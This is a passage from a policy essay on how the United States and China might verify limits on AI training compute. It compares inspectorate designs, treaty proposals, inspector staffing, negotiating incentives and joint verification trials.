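A limit on loss itself would avoid part of the problem, because a developer with a better method would reach the limit sooner. Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for AI companies. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of ability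 and GPT-4o scored 127.

Loss is also harder to verify than FLOP. Inspectors can estimate the FLOP a site could have used from its chips and the time available, but they need the model and a suitable test text to measure loss. They couldn't test a model from a site they hadn't found, so an agreement that limited loss would still need some limit on chips or computing.

### Does the possibility of cheating make verification hopeless?

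If a state can hide a few thousand chips, and needs fewer of them each year, it is tempting to conclude that verification can't work. Harack and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, even though they deliberately make four assumptions that favour the cheat:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
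- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even this secret work.

They still find that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, but these include agreements to share knowledge or pool resources, which a hidden data centre would hardly threaten. They think it would take five years of serious effort before rules on what data centres compute could be verified. If methods keep improving at the rate in Patel and Han's experiments, the computing needed for a given ability will fall more than 20-fold in that time.

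Whether verification is good enough depends on which breaches it has to catch. No scheme will find every hidden chip, but for a limit on training, it would be much easier to meet the American standard for nuclear treaties, which is to detect significant violations in time to respond. With today's methods, 300 hidden chips would need 26 years to complete the example run, so verifiers could ignore them. Verifiers would have a year or two to find 3,000 chips and only weeks to find 30,000, but a site with 30,000 uses about 39 megawatts and is much harder to hide. These margins could shrink quickly, as the table shows, so governments would have to review them every year or so.

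This standard is much harder to meet for a ban on dangerous uses. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that an advanced model might be dangerous even when few people use it. Someone with a copy of a finished model may need only a few servers to run it, and verifiers searching for large data centres would probably miss those servers.

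## Who would inspect, and would rival states agree?

Somebody needs the right to carry out chip counts, network taps and code reviews. Before signing an AI agreement, governments would have to settle who the inspectors are, what they may enter, who can send them, and what happens when they find a breach.

### Four designs for an inspectorate

The simplest arrangement is for the United States and China to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Each government could send its own inspectors to listed data centres an agreed number of times a year without asking permission. The inspectors wouldn't have to be neutral, because they would report to the government that wants to know whether the other is complying. But if they found a breach, other countries would have only one rival's word against the other's. The inspectors would also have no right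 to enter data centres in third countries, where many Chinese customers rent computing power.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a treaty with many members. It would be modelled on the OPCW, which already inspects private industry, and its monitoring system would be modelled on the network that detects nuclear tests. It would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any data operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked. A large enough anomaly would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another.

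With automatic triggers, governments would still disagree about how large an anomaly must be to prompt an inspection, but they would settle that before anyone was under suspicion. A trigger that is too sensitive could send inspectors after thousands of false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. Triggers also need data, which a state could stop volunteering, so negotiators would probably have to count a long gap in reporting as an anomaly.

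The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a new organisation with mutual inspection. A technical body would coordinate the work under the executive council of the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. Each country would also run its own verification, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered.

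In every member country, an AI training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on a permitted list. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the inspectors could face a very large number of requests. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. To verify compliance, the two countries could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that used to do such work.

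If a member accuses another of cheating, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can then demand closer monitoring, require the government to give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China would have to agree to any measure against itself. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may act alone, by sabotaging or even bombing the site, and the others promise not to retaliate. That promise would mean little between two nuclear powers, so the penalties would work mainly against smaller countries.

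AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a fourth design, called Plan A, as a detailed story about the future. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They jointly regulate AI development, and all AI research becomes public. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapsed.

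*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, says that the two governments would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites", and that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. At today's chip numbers, that would still leave about 300,000 H100 equivalents untracked, and a secret project would need only a small part of them. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain about them.

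Plan A and the draft treaty also treat research in opposite ways. Publishing all research would make it harder for one country to gain a secret lead through better methods, but it would also give those methods to anyone with a hidden data centre. Restricting research would slow progress on methods everywhere. But inspectors would have to watch thousands of people as well as machines, and a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a cluster of chips.

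| Design | Who inspects | What they may enter | Who can trigger a visit | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Each government's own staff | Listed sites in the other country | Either government, up to a quota | Talks between the two, then possibly withdrawal |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Staff of a new organisation | The largest facilities, and sites with anomalies | The organisation, a member, or an automatic alarm | Left to negotiators |
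| Draft treaty | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | All declared clusters; suspected sites within 24 hours | The council, by consensus, for suspected sites | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force |
| *AI 2040* | A joint American and Chinese system | Audited data centres | Tracking and audits continue all the time | Case-by-case decisions, backed by the threat to chips |

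The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A, the last entry in the table, is only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see all computing but not how they would make decisions together. One of the plan's defenders replied that the proposal is relatively structureless and that countries would have to "muddle through", but that this would still be much better than the present. That reply is reasonable for questions that can wait, but less reassuring for a suspected breach, when two governments able to destroy each other's data centres might have only days to agree on what the evidence means.

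### Inspectors' pay and loyalties

Under any of these designs, inspectors would need to understand AI well enough to notice deception. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have few better-paid alternatives, but AI companies would want to hire many of the people qualified to inspect them.

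The money itself is not a large obstacle. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check enough chips to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP:

- At $130,000 each, their salaries would come to about $30 million a year.
- At $500,000 each, they would come to $116 million, which is still less than the roughly $150 million the IAEA spent on verification in 2022.
- At $3 million each, they would come to almost $700 million.

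Most of these inspectors would check serial numbers and seals, which doesn't take a leading AI engineer. An inspectorate might need only a few dozen people who could understand a developer's code. The harder problem may be the organisation's own pay rules. International organisations usually pay by grade, so a director might have to defend paying a young engineer several times the director's own salary.

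Governments or companies could instead lend staff for a year or two (secondment). This would keep the inspectorate's knowledge up to date, but the inspectors would still depend on the employers that lent them. The United Nations had this problem in Iraq in the 1990s, where its weapons inspectors were mostly on loan from governments, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy. When the UN replaced that inspectorate in 1999, it made the new inspectors its own employees. An engineer on loan from one AI company would likewise still depend on that company while reading a competitor's code.

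Permanent staff have conflicts of interest too, because they may hope for a job at a company they inspect. The inspectorate could forbid them to take such a job for two years after leaving, but it would probably have to pay them during that time. The OPCW caps employment at seven years, which helps keep staff from becoming too comfortable in their posts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that this cap already drives away experienced people. Such losses would seriously weaken an AI inspectorate if its few experts were hard to replace.

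Inspectors could also come from countries with less at stake. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia is well placed to help because it has no leading AI developers to favour and no advanced project that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that China would not regard an American ally as neutral. A team of Australians and people from a country closer to China might be more acceptable, though mixed teams can deadlock. Mutual inspection needs no neutral inspectors, since each side's bias counters the other's.

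Automation would reduce the number of foreigners who need to enter a building, but somebody would still have to design the equipment, check it for tampering and investigate its alarms. If the false-alarm rate were as high as in Kimpson's early test, a single large site would keep hundreds of investigators busy. Automation would therefore increase the need for skilled engineers, who are the hardest people to recruit.

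### What a leader and a follower would gain

Even a well-staffed inspectorate is useless if governments won't let it in. Their willingness depends largely on what they expect to happen without an agreement. For example, suppose two states are in a winner-takes-all race for a prize worth 100 points, with a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A deal would remove that danger and let them share the prize, but monitoring would reduce each side's gain by 2 points.

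- If the two are evenly matched, each can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 points from racing. An equal deal gives each 50 − 2 = 48, so both should sign.
- If one has an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 points from racing and will refuse an equal deal. The follower can expect only 18 and will want one.
- If the leader gets 75 points in the deal and the follower 25, they end up with 73 and 23 after paying for monitoring. Both do better than by racing.
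- If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 54 points from racing and wants at least 56 from a deal. That adds up to 112, so no division of the prize will satisfy both.

A state that expects a lasting advantage will therefore refuse an equal deal unless it takes the danger very seriously. In the example, the leader would accept an equal split only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 40 percent. A government that considers human extinction far worse than losing the race would accept the split at a lower chance of disaster.

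Rival states have accepted unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain accepted equal limits on their largest warships, and Japan accepted a limit three-fifths as large. An AI agreement could similarly let the leading state keep more chips. But Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so an agreement based on today's balance of power may not last if that balance changes.

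Disagreement about who is ahead may be the more common obstacle, and monitoring could reduce it. If each government could see how many chips the other had, the two would probably form more similar estimates of their chances. Panda and McKeon also argue that governments find it hard to stop planning for the worst when a technology has very serious consequences and they can't see what a rival has. Both sides could then gain from transparency even if they agreed to no limits. However, the state that is ahead could learn that its advantage is larger than it thought, and become less willing to bargain.

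The size of the American lead matters for the same reason. The researchers who drafted the treaty estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that short, the United States can't slow down for long on its own or be very confident of winning. Plan A's defenders argue that China would want a deal if it understood that being a few months behind could be fatal. They accept that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but think the United States would then be more likely to want a deal.

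A government also has to believe that the deal will last. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the claim that verification could make Plan A "trustless". Monitoring can help show whether a state broke a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule once its leaders or its prospects change. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Technical safeguards could reduce the need for several of these kinds of trust, but they can't stop a government from being tempted to leave the deal when it thinks it can win.

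Plan A could make leaving the deal more dangerous. Larsen reports an objection by Tom Davidson, who compares the plan's growing stock of chips to "dry tinder". While the deal held, regulators would keep these chips away from research that makes AI more capable. If it collapsed, both countries could quickly redirect them to that research. Larsen suggests that another version of the plan could limit the number of chips instead. The team's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, a rapid, self-accelerating rise in AI abilities would take about six times as long, giving governments more time to respond.

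Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable every large cluster of AI chips it has. This would deter a small country, but the United States or China could keep its chips, and the other would then have to choose between racing and using force. The draft mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would make a sudden departure less attractive, but either government might fear that the other would use its switch first, or that hackers would trigger it.

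### Where the United States and China stand

Official talks between the United States and China have so far covered AI incidents and principles, and neither government has agreed to inspections. Fears of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for this autumn's meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In September the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which should help them avoid misunderstandings, but neither that channel nor their November agreement on military AI lets either country check on the other.

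The draft treaty describes a possible path from talks like these to a full agreement. Governments begin with joint declarations, then set up secure communications, tell each other confidentially about their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They test ways of verifying how chips are used only after that. The United States and China have taken a few of these early steps. Exchanging lists of data centres would be the first real test of their willingness, because a false list could later embarrass the government that supplied it.

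In its main statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty, opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and supports discussing an international institution within the United Nations. The initiative does not mention admitting foreign inspectors. The kind of organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would fit these principles better than a system run by the United States and its allies would.

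China's record on arms-control inspections is mixed. It accepts OPCW inspections of its chemical industry, but in the 1996 nuclear test-ban talks it opposed letting a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member council approve an inspection. The final text requires 30 votes. This suggests China might accept routine visits under fixed rules but would resist a challenge inspection that is easy to trigger. Inspections triggered automatically could appeal to China because no rival government would be making the accusation, or worry it because no friendly government could block them.

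Distrust of American hardware is another difficulty. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes US export rules of January 2026 that require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. According to the commentary, the rules have increased Chinese concern that someone could tamper with the chips or install backdoors. The same worry would probably apply to American verification equipment.

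Chinese and Western researchers are already working on these questions together. In a paper that appeared on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. The paper doesn't commit either government, but it gives officials ideas that experts from both sides have discussed.

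The United Nations Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI and international security, and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed its members. The council can impose inspections on a country, as it did on Iraq, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. The council might therefore authorise inspections in other states, but it is almost useless for inspecting these two.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes starting in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for tests. The Lowy Institute's article recalls that Australia took the nuclear test-ban treaty to the General Assembly in 1996 after a single state held it up. But a General Assembly vote does not guarantee the consent that inspectors need. The test-ban treaty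 is still not in force, partly because the United States and China signed it but never ratified it.

### Supporters and opponents in the United States

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Supporting this effort wouldn't require the government to accept any limit now. A government that is undecided about slowing down could agree to it, because the tools would give it a choice it doesn't currently have.

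Amodei places agreement with China last in a three-step plan, after embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies. For that last step, Amodei says democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". The steps need not happen strictly in order, Amodei adds.

That flexibility may be necessary. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities, without giving up the American lead. If the lead is only about six months, democracies can't gain that much time alone unless they also hold China back. Anthropic, Amodei's company, favours holding China back, and its paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies must stay ahead and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party]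 to catch up". A larger lead would give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations. It would also make an equal deal less attractive to American leaders and give China more reason to suspect that a slowdown is really meant to keep it behind.

Others doubt there is a problem to negotiate about. Panda and McKeon quote the phrase "becoming a panic", which describes fears about AI, from a CBS News report on David Sacks, the Trump adviser who called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". If the danger is exaggerated, the leader in the invented example has almost no reason to sign. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* concludes that if AI is a race whose winner dominates the world, only the endpoint matters. A government that held this view would see monitoring as a burden with no benefit.

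Some critics object to the monitoring itself and have called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which rejects the description. How much privacy people would lose depends on what the rules cover. A register of data centres with thousands of specialised chips would hardly affect ordinary people, but the draft treaty's interviews with researchers and monitoring of their employment would seriously intrude on their privacy.

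The public is more worried than Sacks. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. The survey doesn't show they would welcome Chinese inspectors in Texas or Virginia. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block it.

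### Expert exchanges and joint trials

Governments don't have to agree on limits before they start testing how to verify them. Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. They think specialists in AI and nuclear weapons should talk to each other much more, because nuclear experts know how technical ideas become diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

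Governments could next test verification methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and the following month Americans did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiments helped by giving negotiators shared data to discuss, but improving political relations also contributed.

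A similar trial for AI could use ordinary chips and publicly available models, so that neither side exposed any secrets. One team would try to hide a training run within its declared work while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles. To measure the false-alarm rate discussed earlier, researchers would need about 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $2.2 million. Sensors and staff would add to this, but the total would be far less than the cost of a large training run.

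Some preparation has begun without the governments. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes work on a pilot rack for recomputing declared jobs and on a testbed where people can try to defeat verification equipment. The Lowy Institute article suggests that Australia support voluntary pilots in working data centres. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so engineers could design monitoring into some of the new ones. Australia's office for nuclear and chemical verification doesn't cover AI, and its new AI Safety Institute has no explicit duty to work on verification.

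The United States and China have not announced a joint trial at a data centre. Harack and colleagues argue that early research and government policy can make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security worries they cause. A trial could also produce discouraging results, such as the hiding team winning most of the time. It would be better for governments to learn this on a rented cluster than after they had come to rely on a treaty for their security.
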